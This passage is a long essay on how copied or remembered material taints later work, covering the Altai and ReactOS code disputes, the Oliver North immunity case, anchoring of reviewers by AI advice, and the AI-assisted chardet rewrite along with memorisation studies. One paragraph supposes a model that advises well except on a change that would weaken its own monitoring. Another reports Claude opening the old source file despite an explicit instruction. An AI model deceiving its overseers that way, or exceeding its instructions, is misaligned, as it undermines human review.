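Pratt did not explain why he used a third of the profit after valuing the copied part at a ninth. The award was nearly ten times the $38,000 in development costs that Altai's expert estimated the company had saved by copying.

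### The claim that would have tested the process

Trade secret law can protect ideas and methods that copyright does not. A rewrite with entirely new code can therefore still use a stolen secret. Arney had brought code to Altai, but he had also proposed the translating component without telling Williams that the idea came from his work on ADAPTER.

In 1991 Pratt dismissed the trade secret claim because, as Computer Associates had argued it, it duplicated the copyright claim, and federal copyright law overrides such state claims. He noted that otherwise he would have had to examine the conflicting evidence about how Altai carried out the rewrite. The appeals court agreed at first, but changed its mind on rehearing and sent the claim back to him. Walker explained that OSCAR 3.5 might contain ADAPTER's secrets even if it contained none of its protected expression, and that Altai knew about the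 theft when it wrote the new version. A trial of that claim would have had to look closely at what Arney told Williams and what Williams put in the lists.

That trial never took place. Pratt (1993), in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc*, ruled that the claim was filed too late. Texas law allowed two years to sue, and Arney had begun copying in 1984, four years before the lawsuit. Computer Associates had asked to present newly discovered evidence, but the dismissal made that request moot.

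In the Texas Supreme Court's opinion in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc*, Enoch (1996) confirmed that the two-year period for suing did not start when the owner discovered the theft. He reasoned that vigilant owners can usually detect such thefts in time. Arney had taken printed code with him, and a log of who held which documents could have exposed him. The ruling was somewhat harsh on Computer Associates, since Altai had conceded that the company had no reason to know about the copying before 1988. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit then ended the case in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc* (1996). According to *Baker Hughes v. Keco*, Texas later changed its law to allow three years from when the owner discovers the theft or should have discovered it.

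One of the Texas judges wrote in a separate opinion that the new OSCAR used none of Computer Associates' trade secrets, although no court had tried that question. After eight years of litigation, Altai had shown that its new code was not substantially similar to ADAPTER, but nobody had ruled on whether Williams had let anything else into the rewrite.

### The allegation against ReactOS

ReactOS had a vaguer problem. On 17 January 2006 a developer, Birr (2006), told the project's mailing list that he was leaving. When others asked why, he said he had compared ReactOS with disassembled code from Windows 2000 and XP (machine code turned back into instructions that a person can read). He believed some of his colleagues were disassembling Windows to write ReactOS.

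He posted side by side two versions of the routine that runs when a program asks the kernel, the core of the operating system, for a service. While looking into a bug, he had noticed a piece of code called BadStack that he thought made no sense in ReactOS at that stage. Both systems checked a certain memory pointer and, if its value was wrong, behaved as though the processor had met an invalid instruction. They also saved data in the same order and wrote the same marker, 0xBADB0D00, into memory.

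Alex Ionescu, who had written the ReactOS version, replied that he had looked at the disassembled code and copied the check. But he said the only way to write it was to compare two registers, unless swapping their order counted as a second way. He added that the saved data had a fixed layout and that anyone who had studied Windows crash reports would know the marker. He also pointed out that Windows copied one value into a register before saving it, while his code saved it directly. He admitted that he had taken some older parts of the code from another programmer's disassembly of Windows.

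Birr asked whether there was also only one way to handle a failed check. Ionescu's argument about the registers does not settle this. A kernel could, for instance, stop the machine with an error message when it finds a bad pointer. A shared choice that nothing required, like the unneeded instructions in Atari's program, is better evidence of copying than a shared comparison of two registers. The one difference Ionescu mentioned proves little, since someone copying the original could easily change an instruction.

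Ionescu also said that his comments and the code's tidy structure showed he understood it. Steven Edwards, who worked on both ReactOS and a related project called Wine, answered that plans for a bank robbery can be clearly commented too. A control would have been more useful than either argument. The project could have given the required data layout to a kernel programmer who had never seen Windows code, then checked whether the result contained anything like BadStack.

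### New rules and missing records

ReactOS already had a policy that developers could study reverse-engineered code but not include it. The developers disagreed about what this meant. Casper Hornstrup thought they could use information from disassembled code as long as they did not copy the code, and he recommended a clean room to remove the temptation. Aleksey Bragin asked whether a constant found in the disassembly counted as information. This is hard to answer for a constant like the marker 0xBADB0D00. If debugging tools look for that exact number, it belongs in the specification, but if nothing depends on it, copying it reproduces an arbitrary choice from the original code.

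Later in January, Edwards announced that ReactOS would respond by requiring a clean room for all reverse engineering from then on. It would also audit its entire source tree and rewrite everything that developers had produced in any other way. Anyone contributing major code would have to sign the policy.

A fourth rule applied to four developers who had seen leaked Windows source code before they joined. They had told the project privately which parts they had seen, and they could no longer work on the matching parts of ReactOS. Someone who had read the Windows source for version.dll, for example, could not work on the ReactOS version of that file.

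Robert Shearman wanted to exclude the four because there was no record of what they had seen, so any chance resemblance in their work could look like copying. Edwards replied that by the same logic nobody who had seen AT&T's Unix code could write for Linux. He also did not want to ban a teenager for life for downloading something foolish, although a lawyer he had consulted had in effect suggested a ban. The developers had already voted against a stricter rule.

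Edwards's rule was more lenient, but it depended on four people remembering exactly what they had read. George Harrison's case shows how wrong an honest memory can be. The developers might also have used what they learned in other files, because a technique for managing memory in one part of Windows could be just as useful in another.

### An audit without an end date

In mid-February 2006 the developers began discussing how to make sure the audit was carried out. After a vote, the project locked the files that nobody had audited. Anyone could still download and build the whole system, but developers could not change a locked file until it passed the audit. Reviewers looked for anything strange in the code and searched for public documentation that would explain it. If there was none, the project had to take further action, such as writing the missing documentation or rewriting some or all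 of the code.

Finding documentation afterwards shows that the programmer could have learned something legitimately, but not that he did. A record, made at the time, of which manual he had open would have been much better evidence.

Edwards had warned that the audit could take years. It reached 95.3 per cent by about September 2006, and in February 2007 Knauer (2007), in *[OT] ReactOS*, quoted Wikipedia's figure of 96.5 per cent, with the remaining code still locked. At that pace the rest would have taken well over a year. The reviewers presumably passed the easy files first, and the low-level code that had started the dispute was the hardest to clear.

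In a September 2007 email headed *Audit*, Bragin wrote that a single progress bar could not measure the work, because it also depended on where each piece of code came from, whether documentation existed, and what an outside reviewer found. He considered an outside reviewer essential but planned to bring one in later, when more of the system was stable. For results, he referred people to the project's record of code changes. That record shows what the developers rewrote, who changed each line and when, but not what that person had been reading.

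Because of the doubts, ReactOS also lost Wine as a partner. Wine lets Windows programs run on Linux and had much to gain from sharing code with ReactOS. In March 2007 Hailfinger (2007), in *Code audit*, quoted another Wine contributor as saying that Wine would accept nothing that might have come from ReactOS until an independent organisation had audited the whole project. Hailfinger then asked about Wine's own audit, which had covered half of its code a year earlier. White (2007), in *Code audit*, replied that it was continuing slowly while the Software Freedom Law Center, which gives legal help to free-software projects, built tools to automate it.

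### The cost of recording, repairing and auditing

Altai's rewrite took six work-months, compared with the four months Arney had spent on the original. It required little work because Altai knew where the copied code came from, who had brought it in and which component contained it. Altai also had an older version of ZEKE to start from. The damages and legal fees were additional, but they resulted from the first version rather than the repair.

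ReactOS lacked most of those advantages, so it had to examine everything. The work such an audit takes depends on the size of the whole code base, even if only a small part is copied. Suppose a project has 10,000 functions, of which 100 are copied, and reviewers catch 95 per cent of the copied ones but also suspect 10 per cent of the clean ones. They will flag 95 copied functions and 990 clean ones. About nine-tenths of the functions they investigate or rewrite will be clean, and five copied ones will remain in the code.

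Keeping records from the start takes much less work than that. If a project makes 5,000 changes a year and programmers spend two minutes per change noting what they consulted, the total is about 167 hours, or one person's work for a month. Separating the people as well takes much more work, because every component then needs a written specification. A small project might reasonably log all changes and separate people only for code that closely follows someone else's.

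A log is useful only if its entries are accurate. Arney falsely told Computer Associates in his exit interview that he had kept none of its proprietary information. For AI-written code, the editing software can automatically record which version of which model produced each line. If a company later learns that one version has been writing a faulty encryption routine, it can find and replace that version's code, as Altai did with OSCAR. Without those records, it would have to search everything its programmers had released since they started using the model.

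## United States v. North: when decision-makers cannot show they were unaffected

Computer Associates had to prove that Altai copied its program, so doubts about the parameter lists counted in Altai's favour. When the government has forced a suspect to talk and then wants to prosecute him, American law requires the government to prove that what he said did not affect its case.

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets people refuse to give evidence against themselves. Congress or a prosecutor can overcome a refusal by granting use immunity, a promise that nobody will use the testimony, or anything derived from it, against the witness in a criminal case. The witness must then answer, but the government may still prosecute with evidence from other sources. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court upheld use immunity on condition that prosecutors prove their evidence has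 a wholly independent source. In a passage that the Justice Department's *Derivative Use Immunity* reprints for prosecutors, Justice Powell wrote for the Court that this burden "is not limited to a negation of taint", so prosecutors must show where each piece of evidence came from.

### Sealing off the prosecutors

In November 1986 a newspaper in Lebanon revealed that the American government had been secretly selling arms to Iran. Officials had passed some of the proceeds to the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua, although Congress had banned military aid to them. Oliver North, a Marine lieutenant colonel on the National Security Council staff, ran much of the operation. Congress wanted his account quickly, but Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel investigating the affair, wanted to be able to put him on trial.

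Walsh warned Congress that immunity might make a prosecution impossible. The Office of Independent Counsel's *History of the Investigation*, part of his final report, records that he won a short delay: the committees agreed not to vote on immunity for North before 4 June 1987 or call him to testify publicly before 23 June. Walsh's teams used the time for what they called "canning", filing case summaries, draft indictments, witness leads and trial exhibits under seal with the court. The court's date on these papers could later help prove what the prosecutors had known before North testified.

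Walsh also doubled his staff, so that a small "tainted" group could follow the news for everyone else. *United States v. Poindexter* (Gesell, 1988), the trial judge's opinion on these precautions, describes the routine. Tainted staff cut references to immunised testimony out of newspaper clippings and transcripts before the prosecutors read them. The prosecutors switched off any broadcast that approached the subject. They reported accidental exposures, usually a headline or a few seconds of television, to a lawyer who by then had no other part in the case. He handled about 75 reports in ten months, and Gesell thought only two or three had any real significance. Time's *Here Comes the Prosecutor* reports that when Congress published its 690-page report on the affair, Walsh vowed not to pick it up.

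North testified for six days in July 1987, live on national television. The prosecutors' isolation held, but it also kept them from learning relevant facts. That same month John Poindexter, North's former boss, told Congress on television that he had destroyed a document in which the president authorised an arms shipment. According to the Office of Independent Counsel's *United States v. Oliver L. North*, Walsh's team left this out of Poindexter's indictment because they first heard of it in 1989, when North mentioned it at his own trial.

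### The witnesses had watched television

During ten days of jury selection, Gesell also excused everyone who remembered anything of North's testimony before Congress. He warned each witness to speak only from personal knowledge and not to repeat anything they had learned from that testimony. One prospective witness said he could not do that, and Gesell sent him away.

He did not try to find out whether North's testimony had jogged the other witnesses' memories. He assumed it had jogged many of them, but thought this harmless as long as they told the truth. Memory, he wrote, "can be stirred by a shaggy dog or a broken promise", and no judge could work out what a witness would have remembered otherwise. In May 1989 the jury convicted North on three of twelve counts: helping to obstruct Congress, destroying or falsifying official documents, and accepting a home security system as an illegal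 gift.

In July 1990, the D.C. Circuit set the convictions aside by two votes to one in *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990). The majority accepted that Walsh had shielded his prosecutors from North's testimony, but many witnesses were "thoroughly soaked" in it. One CIA lawyer, who was on a team that prepared CIA employees to testify, had watched most of it, videotaped it and annotated the transcripts. A senior Justice Department official had watched it in his office while leading the team that prepared the Attorney General, who then appeared before the grand jury seven times.

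Robert McFarlane, a former national security adviser and one of the main witnesses against North, troubled the judges most. He testified to Congress before North did, then asked to return after hearing North's testimony. The second time, he revised his account and recalled things he had not remembered before. He later testified at North's trial, where nobody examined how much of his evidence came from North's testimony.

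The judges explained why truthful testimony was not enough by imagining a witness who had seen something important and completely forgotten it. He remembers it while listening from the public gallery as the defendant testifies under immunity. His own testimony at trial may be accurate and firsthand, but the prosecution has it only because it forced the defendant to speak. Gesell's warning could not solve this, because witnesses cannot trace each memory back to what prompted it.

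The majority therefore ordered a new inquiry into the evidence, witness by witness and, if necessary, "line-by-line and item-by-item". Prosecutors could satisfy it by showing that a witness had never been exposed to North's testimony, or that they had recorded the witness's full testimony before any exposure. Gesell had checked whether Walsh found each witness independently, but not whether exposure had changed what the witness said.

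### Wald's objection

The dissenting judge, Patricia Wald, thought nobody could meet this standard in a case that had been on television. Her main practical point was that prosecutors cannot record all the useful testimony before the defendant testifies, because one witness's answer can suggest a new question for an earlier witness. Still, nearly all the grand jury evidence on the three counts predated North's appearance, and his lawyers had not identified any trial testimony that had changed because of it.

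She also objected to the passive phrase "were thoroughly soaked" because the officials had exposed themselves to North's immunized testimony. They had served in the same administration as North and knew the *Kastigar* rule. Under the majority's rule, a witness who wanted to protect a colleague could make his own evidence unusable by watching the colleague's immunized testimony on television.

Wald proposed a compromise. Prosecutors would first show that their leads and questions were independent, that they and the judge had warned the witnesses, and that they had given the defence all the witnesses' earlier recorded statements. The court would then hold a full hearing only if the defence produced a specific sign of taint, such as a memory that improved after exposure.

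The majority answered Wald in November, in a second opinion also called *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990). They wrote that advance recording was one way to meet the burden and that others might exist. A judge could decide that a witness who had seen only a headline was unaffected. But some witnesses would probably say they could not tell how much the exposure had affected them, and that uncertainty had to count against the prosecution. The majority also thought that McFarlane's change of story would meet Wald's own test for a specific sign of taint. They seem to have been right about this. Wald relied on Gesell's comparison of McFarlane's trial testimony with what McFarlane had told the grand jury before North testified, but no one had cross-examined McFarlane about how North's testimony had affected his own.

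The Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal in May 1991, and the case went back to Gesell. At a two-day hearing, McFarlane said that North's testimony had affected him deeply and "colored" what he said at the trial. Walsh agreed to drop the remaining charges, and Gesell dismissed them that September.

Poindexter's case went the same way, although his trial judge had been more careful. *Political Oversight and the Rule of Law*, by the Office of Independent Counsel, explains that the judge compared the witnesses' expected testimony with their earlier recorded statements and called in the five whom the records did not clear. One of them was North, now a witness against his old boss, who said he could no longer separate what he had seen from what he had heard Poindexter tell Congress. The judge decided that North was lying to help a friend and let him testify. In *United States v. Poindexter*,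 the appeals court, in an opinion by Ginsburg, reversed all five convictions because the prosecution had not met its burden. Abner Mikva, dissenting in part, complained that defendants now needed only "a well timed case of amnesia" from a witness.

A line-by-line inquiry can also keep evidence from being thrown out. After Blackwater security guards killed civilians in Baghdad in 2007, newspapers reported statements the guards had been compelled to make, and the main grand jury witnesses read the reports. According to the D.C. Circuit (2011), the government then presented a reduced case to a second grand jury. The trial judge still dismissed the charges, but the appeals court revived them because he had rejected witnesses' entire testimony when perhaps only parts were tainted.

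### Reviewers who have read the model's advice

A radiologist who reads an AI model's diagnosis before looking at the scan is in McFarlane's position, as is an engineer who learns that a model has rated a software change as safe before reviewing it. If someone later asks the engineer whether the rating swayed her, she may sincerely say no and be wrong, as George Harrison was about his song. Telling her to use her own judgement has the same weakness as Gesell's warning. A software system called CaMeL keeps an AI agent's planning separate from untrusted text, but a reviewer cannot separate her judgement from what she has already read in the same way.

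Forensic scientists also use a form of canning. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the examiners had partly reasoned backwards, "seeing" matching details in the smudged Madrid print after they had studied Mayfield's clear ones.

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, had tested how strongly such a suggestion can sway experts. They gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that he had declared a match years earlier in real casework, and told him it was the pair the FBI had got wrong. Only one stood by his earlier verdict. Three called the prints a definite non-match, and one could not decide. The sample was tiny, but each examiner served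 as his own control because his earlier judgement was on file.

The remedy is called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner first marks and records the details of the print from the crime scene, without seeing the suspect's. She then gets the suspect's print to compare. She may still revise her first analysis, within limits, but she has to record what she changed and when. Information with no bearing on the comparison, such as a confession, stays out of her file.

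Someone else then has to decide what each examiner needs and hold back the rest, and that person can make mistakes. For example, an examiner may need to know that a print came from a curved bottle, because the curve distorts it, but the same note might include the name of the bottle's owner.

### What committing first changes

Committing to an answer before seeing an AI's advice makes people more independent of the model, even when the model is right. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi, Lungren and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to identify findings in animals' X-rays with an AI tool. Some saw the tool's findings from the start, and others had to enter a provisional answer first. Those who committed first agreed with the tool less often, whether or not it was correct, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The extra step did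 not make them slower overall. This is a mixed result for reviewers who are supposed to catch a model's errors, because some of the added independence was stubbornness.

The order of information matters even when nobody commits to anything. One experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026) showed about 290 people a possibly misleading number, called an anchor, either before or after the background facts they needed for an estimate. Each person's score was the distance between their estimate and the anchor, divided by the distance between the true value and the anchor, so a low score means a strong pull from the anchor. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came after the facts. If the true value were 100 and the anchor 200, those scores would correspond to estimates of about 149 and 132. The paper puts the effect at 0.52 standard deviations, but the averages and spreads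 it reports imply nearly 0.8. The anchors were not AI advice, but a model's estimate at the top of a case file could have much the same effect. Moving the estimate to the end would probably help, though these figures suggest that much of the pull would remain.

Advice sometimes has no visible effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind changed what they did with the money. Everyone who received advice had stated a preference before the conversation began, which may have made them less likely to change their minds. Testing this would require another group who talked to the model before settling on a figure.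 People may also hold firmer views about their own money than about a blurry X-ray.

Recording people's first answers lets an organisation measure how much AI advice influences them, even if it protects nobody from that influence. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment in which people made 50 predictions with AI advice, tracked how often participants switched from their first answer to the AI's, and how often they ended up right after first disagreeing with it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) had participants give both an answer and a confidence rating before they saw any advice. A hospital that kept such records could see whether its doctors were switching towards good advice or bad. If it recorded only their final answers, it would, like Gesell, have no way to tell what they would have thought otherwise.

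### When the influence is welcome

*Kastigar* bars true information as well as false because the rule protects a defendant from his own compelled testimony. A patient has no similar reason to keep true information from her doctor. In Sweden's MASAI trial (Hernström et al., 2025), about 106,000 women had mammograms read either by the usual two radiologists or with AI support. The software scored each scan for risk, sent most to one radiologist instead of two, and marked suspicious areas. With AI support, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44 per cent fewer readings with almost the same rate of false alarms. The trial doesn't separate the benefit of the marks from that of sorting the scans, but radiologists who refused to look at the software's output would have struggled to match these results.

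A reviewer who ignores a good model can miss useful corrections. Suppose she is right on 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions, the model is right on 90 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 26 questions in every hundred, and she will be right on 8 of those and the model on 18. If she always keeps her first answer, she misses 18 corrections to avoid 8 errors. If she records her answer before looking at the model's, she can identify the 26 questions that deserve a second look.

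The tradeoff changes if the model might be deceptive. If a model gives excellent advice on routine software changes and bad advice only on the one change that would weaken its own monitoring, its advice will still be excellent on average. A reviewer who has learned to defer to it will probably defer on that change too. For that kind of decision, it makes sense to have the reviewer commit to a judgment before she sees the model's recommendation, even if she then sticks to it stubbornly and makes more ordinary mistakes.

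The reviewer also has to form her judgement from material that the model did not prepare. Under *Kastigar*, prosecutors may not use forced testimony even as a lead to find a witness. Similarly, if a model has condensed forty bids into a two-page summary, a reviewer who writes down her verdict before reading the model's recommendation has still judged only the summary, and she would have to read the bids to judge independently.

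## The chardet rewrite: an AI model as the clean side

In March 2026, a developer asked a language model to rewrite chardet, a Python library that works out which character encoding a piece of text uses. The same byte can stand for é in one encoding and for a Russian letter in another, so software that guesses wrong displays gibberish. Chardet was probably in the model's training data, which made it uncertain how much of the rewrite came from the original code. Robert McFarlane's evidence raised a similar problem, because nobody could tell how much of it came from his own memory and how much from watching Oliver North on television.

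Mark Pilgrim converted Mozilla's detection code by hand to create chardet, which he released in 2006. He left the public internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has made every release since July 2012. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* counts nearly 700 changes by Blanchard and 48 by the next most active contributor.

Pilgrim had released chardet under the LGPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it under the same terms. This kept chardet out of Python's standard library, the modules that come with every Python installation. In 2021, Blanchard said he would change the licence if he could (quoted in Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*).

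On 2 March 2026 he released version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the code if they keep the copyright notice. chardet's *Changelog* (2026) describes it as a ground-up rewrite with the same name and interface. It was 41 times faster than version 6 and correctly identified the encoding of 96.8 per cent of 2,179 test files, an improvement of 2.3 percentage points.

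### Five days with Claude Code

*Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Blanchard's account of the work. Blanchard used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to turn a list of requirements into a design document. He then started an empty repository with no access to the old source code and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL- or GPL-licensed code. Claude wrote the new library, and Blanchard reviewed, tested and revised every piece of it with Claude's help. The detailed plan is dated 25 February, five days before the release. Altai's programmers had needed about six work-months to replace OSCAR.

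Blanchard then compared the versions with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that reduces each program to a sequence of structural elements, such as assignments and loops, and looks for long matching stretches. Renaming variables therefore does not hide copying. The new release had a maximum similarity of 1.29 per cent with the previous one and 0.64 per cent with version 1.1. Other releases mostly scored between 80 and 93 per cent.

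### How the old code could have got in

Blanchard agreed that he had not run a traditional clean room. He knew the original better than anyone, yet he set the requirements, reviewed the results and asked for changes. He could have passed on parts of the old design through the design document and his corrections. At Altai, by contrast, Arney had no contact with the programmers who wrote the replacement.

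In *chardet rewrite controversy*, for example, Blanchard requires the new version to avoid large dictionaries written out in the source code, because Python 3.12 takes so long to import them. He probably learned this from maintaining the old version. The requirement contains none of the old code, but a programmer without his experience might not have thought of it.

Blanchard left much better records than Altai. Nobody wrote down what Arney told Williams, but Blanchard typed his instructions to Claude, and he has published transcript evidence for every time Claude accessed the old code. Willison found one such case in the plan. Claude had looked at charsets.py, which lists character sets and their properties. The copyright risk is probably small because such a list is mostly factual, but Claude still read part of the old code despite the empty repository Blanchard had set up and his explicit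 instruction.

The old program can also influence the rewrite through its interface and tests. Programs that use chardet depend on its function names and the form of its answers, so the rewrite had to keep them. A test file is a piece of text labeled with its correct encoding, which is also mostly fact. But if someone settled a doubtful case years ago by accepting the old program's answer, any rewrite that passes that test will give the same answer, right or wrong.

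The model's training is the hardest route to close, because starting with an empty repository does not remove what the model has already learned. The old versions had been public for up to twenty years, so Claude had very likely learned from them, although outsiders cannot confirm it. Blanchard himself titled one section of his account "Claude already knows chardet".

The instruction to avoid LGPL code does not solve this either, because to follow it the model would have to recognise where its own code comes from. In *Recreating Adobe*, Guadamuz (2026) asked a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, what it could do with software. Its reply included the caveat that it can't always tell whether its code resembles code from its training. A model's description of itself is weak evidence, but this caveat is plausible.

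### Pilgrim's objection

Two days after the release, Pilgrim reappeared and told the maintainers that they had no right to change the licence. He wrote that they had had "ample exposure" to the original and that adding "a fancy code generator" gave them no additional rights. Blanchard replied that a clean room is only a means of producing code that does not derive from the original. He believed he had shown by direct measurement that the new code did not.

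Copyright law supports him on the first point, because NEC won even though its engineer had studied Intel's microcode. The second point depends on whether the measurement can detect the relevant kind of copying. Corbet points out that if a model translated chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, a similarity checker would find little in common, yet most people would say the translation was derived from the original.

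Later that month, Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, said he saw no basis for requiring chardet 7.0.0 to use the LGPL. As far as he knew, nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified any protected expression from earlier versions that survived in the new one. He added that he would not have chosen the MIT licence himself. In *The Chardet Controversy*, the lawyer Meeker writes that Fontana's copyright analysis is probably right. As in the Altai case, the accuser has to prove copying.

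Meeker also suggests that an AI model can act as a neutral party between the person who writes the specification and the person who implements it. That would work with a model that had never been trained on chardet, but Claude's training data probably included more versions of it than most programmers have seen.

On 24 March, according to chardet's changelog, Blanchard replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD, which doesn't require a copyright notice, and applied it to all earlier 7.x releases. Meeker sees this as an attempt to avoid the question of whether anyone can own copyright in AI-written code. The change does not affect Pilgrim's complaint. The dispute does not appear to have reached a court, and Corbet had expected the new licence to stand unless Pilgrim hired lawyers. Corbet also thought that far fewer people would have objected if Blanchard had published the same code under a new name.

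### What a similarity of 1.29 per cent can show

The high scores between older releases show that JPlag detects ordinary inheritance, where most of the code stays the same from one release to the next, but not how it scores a disguised copy. Blanchard could have tested this by asking a model to rewrite every module of the old source code in a different style. If those deliberate copies had scored 40 per cent, his 1.29 per cent would be good evidence of independence. If they had also scored 1 per cent, his figure would be nearly worthless as evidence, because JPlag would give copied and independent versions the same score.

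A control rewrite like the one in *NEC v. Intel* would help less here, because a score of 1.29 per cent is unlikely to be much higher than the score for independently written code.

### Recall in an empty workspace

Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, tested a setup much like Blanchard's on a larger scale. They asked 13 models to build 186 programs, each based on a public project on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model got a written specification and an empty workspace, with no internet access. To look for memorised code, the researchers divided each result into overlapping windows of 12 tokens (a token is roughly a word, number or symbol) and calculated the share of windows that also appeared in the original project.

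Claude Fable 5 exceeded 50 per cent overlap on 30 of the 186 tasks and 75 per cent on 13, with a maximum of 98 per cent. Claude Opus 5 exceeded 50 per cent on 25 tasks, Opus 4.8 on 24, Kimi K3 on four and Claude Sonnet 5 on two. The other eight models did not exceed 50 per cent on any task.

Those eight models serve as a control because they worked from the same specifications. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 61 per cent of the tasks, close to Fable 5's 65 per cent, and its overlap never exceeded 14.4 per cent. The specifications therefore did not force the models to write the original code, and the most likely explanation for the high overlaps is that some models had memorised it. Overlap for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, never exceeded 34 per cent, so low overlap in one version of a model is weak evidence that the next version's will also be low.

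Copying so much of the original did not reliably help, and a program can evidently repeat most of a working project and still fail the tests. Fable 5 did slightly worse on its high-overlap tasks than on the others, while Opus 5 did 9.6 percentage points better.

### Recalled logic in new words

Counting shared windows finds only code that the model repeats almost word for word. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, looked for functions whose logic a model had retained while changing the wording. They took functions of 10 to 50 lines from the training data of four open models and kept those with distinctive logic, such as hard-coded business rules. They then gave a model each function's opening line and some of the code before it, and had the model write the rest.

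A coding agent invented about ten inputs for each function and ran both the original and the model's version on them. It compared everything it could observe, including returned values, error messages and changes to files. If the two agreed on at least 80 per cent of the inputs, Meeus and colleagues treated them as functionally equivalent.

To separate recall from independent solutions, they gave the same prompt to a reference model, usually an earlier copy of the same model from before it trained on the data in question. They counted a function as functionally memorised only if the later model reproduced its behaviour, the reference model did not, and the wording differed enough for a text comparison to miss it. (A formal definition of a clean room for AI models rests on a similar comparison.)

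In one example, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The model that had trained on it wrote a completely restructured version that gave the same output as the original on 80 per cent of the inputs, while the reference model's version matched on none.

Between 0.3 and 3.4 per cent of the functions met all three conditions, depending on the model and the programming language. In tests of the largest model, text comparison missed 92 per cent of the functions that the execution tests flagged. Two-thirds of the functions that text comparison did flag shared things like boilerplate and comments with the originals but did not behave like them.

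These rates do not transfer directly to chardet. The models in the experiment saw the code just before each function, which is a stronger prompt than a design document. They had also trained on more than the sampled functions, so some apparent recall may reflect better general programming ability. Blanchard also could not have run the test on Claude, because outsiders do not have a copy of Claude from before it saw chardet.

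The tests are also slow, taking two to five minutes per function. Meeus and colleagues had language models judge whether two functions were equivalent, and the best judge identified 68 per cent of the real matches while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. If 200 of 10,000 functions match, such a judge will find 136, miss 64 and raise 98 false alarms. That is accurate enough to choose which functions to test fully, but not to show that a whole program contains no matches.

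### Looking for recall in the transcripts

A model may also show signs of recalling the original software while it works. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to rebuild biological AI tools from either the abstract or the full text of a scientific paper. Another model then searched the transcripts of all 72 attempts for details of the original software that the agents could not have found in their materials. It flagged seven attempts as clear cases of recall and 17 as suggestive. Of these 24 flagged attempts, 17 involved ProteinMPNN, a widely copied protein-design tool from 2022.

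Muthupandiyan and colleagues also measured what share of the agents' code matched the original exactly in runs of at least 25 tokens. The judge flagged five of the six ProteinMPNN attempts by the model Qwen3.8-2.4T, yet the average overlap was 0.2 per cent or less. Kimi K3 showed clear signs of recall in all three of its attempts with the full paper, and its overlap averaged 2.7 per cent. If the judge was right, a model can draw on its memory of a program and still produce almost no matching text.

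The judge was not always right, though. It flagged three attempts to rebuild a tool whose code has never been public. The agent had the full paper in all three, so the judge may have mistaken details from the paper for recall. It also flagged more attempts when the agent had the full paper than when it had the abstract, which fits that explanation. Someone could scan Blanchard's transcripts the same way, and a clear case of recall would be informative. Finding none would be weaker evidence, because a model can use what it learned in training without mentioning it.

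### Walls between coding agents

Blanchard relied mainly on an instruction and an empty folder. *Clean Room Architecture*, the technical guide to a clean-room tool for coding agents, warns that "Prompt instructions alone do not form a boundary". In that tool, one agent reads the original source and drafts a description of its behaviour. A second agent, which cannot open the source, removes private names, copied comments and anything structured like the original code from the draft. Other agents plan, write and polish the new program using only the approved description and permitted public references.

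Each role has its own folders, and a small program checks whether an agent's role allows it to open or change a file before it does so. Agents on the exposed side can influence those on the clean side only through saved, checked files, and the agent that writes the code may not ask the exposed side for guidance. Gary Davidian, by contrast, regularly sent questions to NEC in Tokyo. Folder names must not hint at the original's name. This rule protects private names, but it might also make the model less likely to recall the original, since the word "chardet" is a strong cue.

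Such checks would probably have kept Claude out of charsets.py, but they work only if the software running the agents reports each file access to the checking program, and the guide acknowledges that some software does not. The larger gap is that all the agents can run on the same model, and separate folders cannot remove what that model learned in training. The system should therefore work best for private source code that was never in the training data, and it offers much less protection for a popular open-source library.

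The ArtCraft applications, which attracted wide attention in October 2026, show the opposite combination. Their developer, Brandon Thomas, reportedly used Claude Opus 5.5 to recreate seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop. The project describes them as clean-room reimplementations based on public specifications and on observing how Adobe's software behaves. Adobe keeps its source code private, so Claude had probably seen far less of it than of chardet's. But Guadamuz notes that it was still unclear how much of the code Claude had written, or whether the clean-room claim would survive scrutiny. InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026) reports that the project rated itself 45 per cent ready for real work in its roadmap.

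Even if the claim is true, it covers only Adobe's code. A model asked for a Photoshop replacement could still draw on open-source image editors in its training data, which a clean room built to exclude Adobe's code would not keep out.

The label also doesn't show whether anyone has checked the result. In September, Willison (2026) quoted the developer of Paint.NET, another image editor, on a "clean-room" replacement for a Microsoft graphics component. Claude had written the replacement, and the developer said he could not possibly review its 180,000 lines.

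### When the recalled code is a vulnerability

None of these experiments measured how often models recall security flaws. But a model that can reproduce hard-coded city values in a new form can presumably also reproduce a missing safety check. Searching for the text of known vulnerable code would probably miss that flaw, just as text search missed most of the recalled functions that Meeus and colleagues found.

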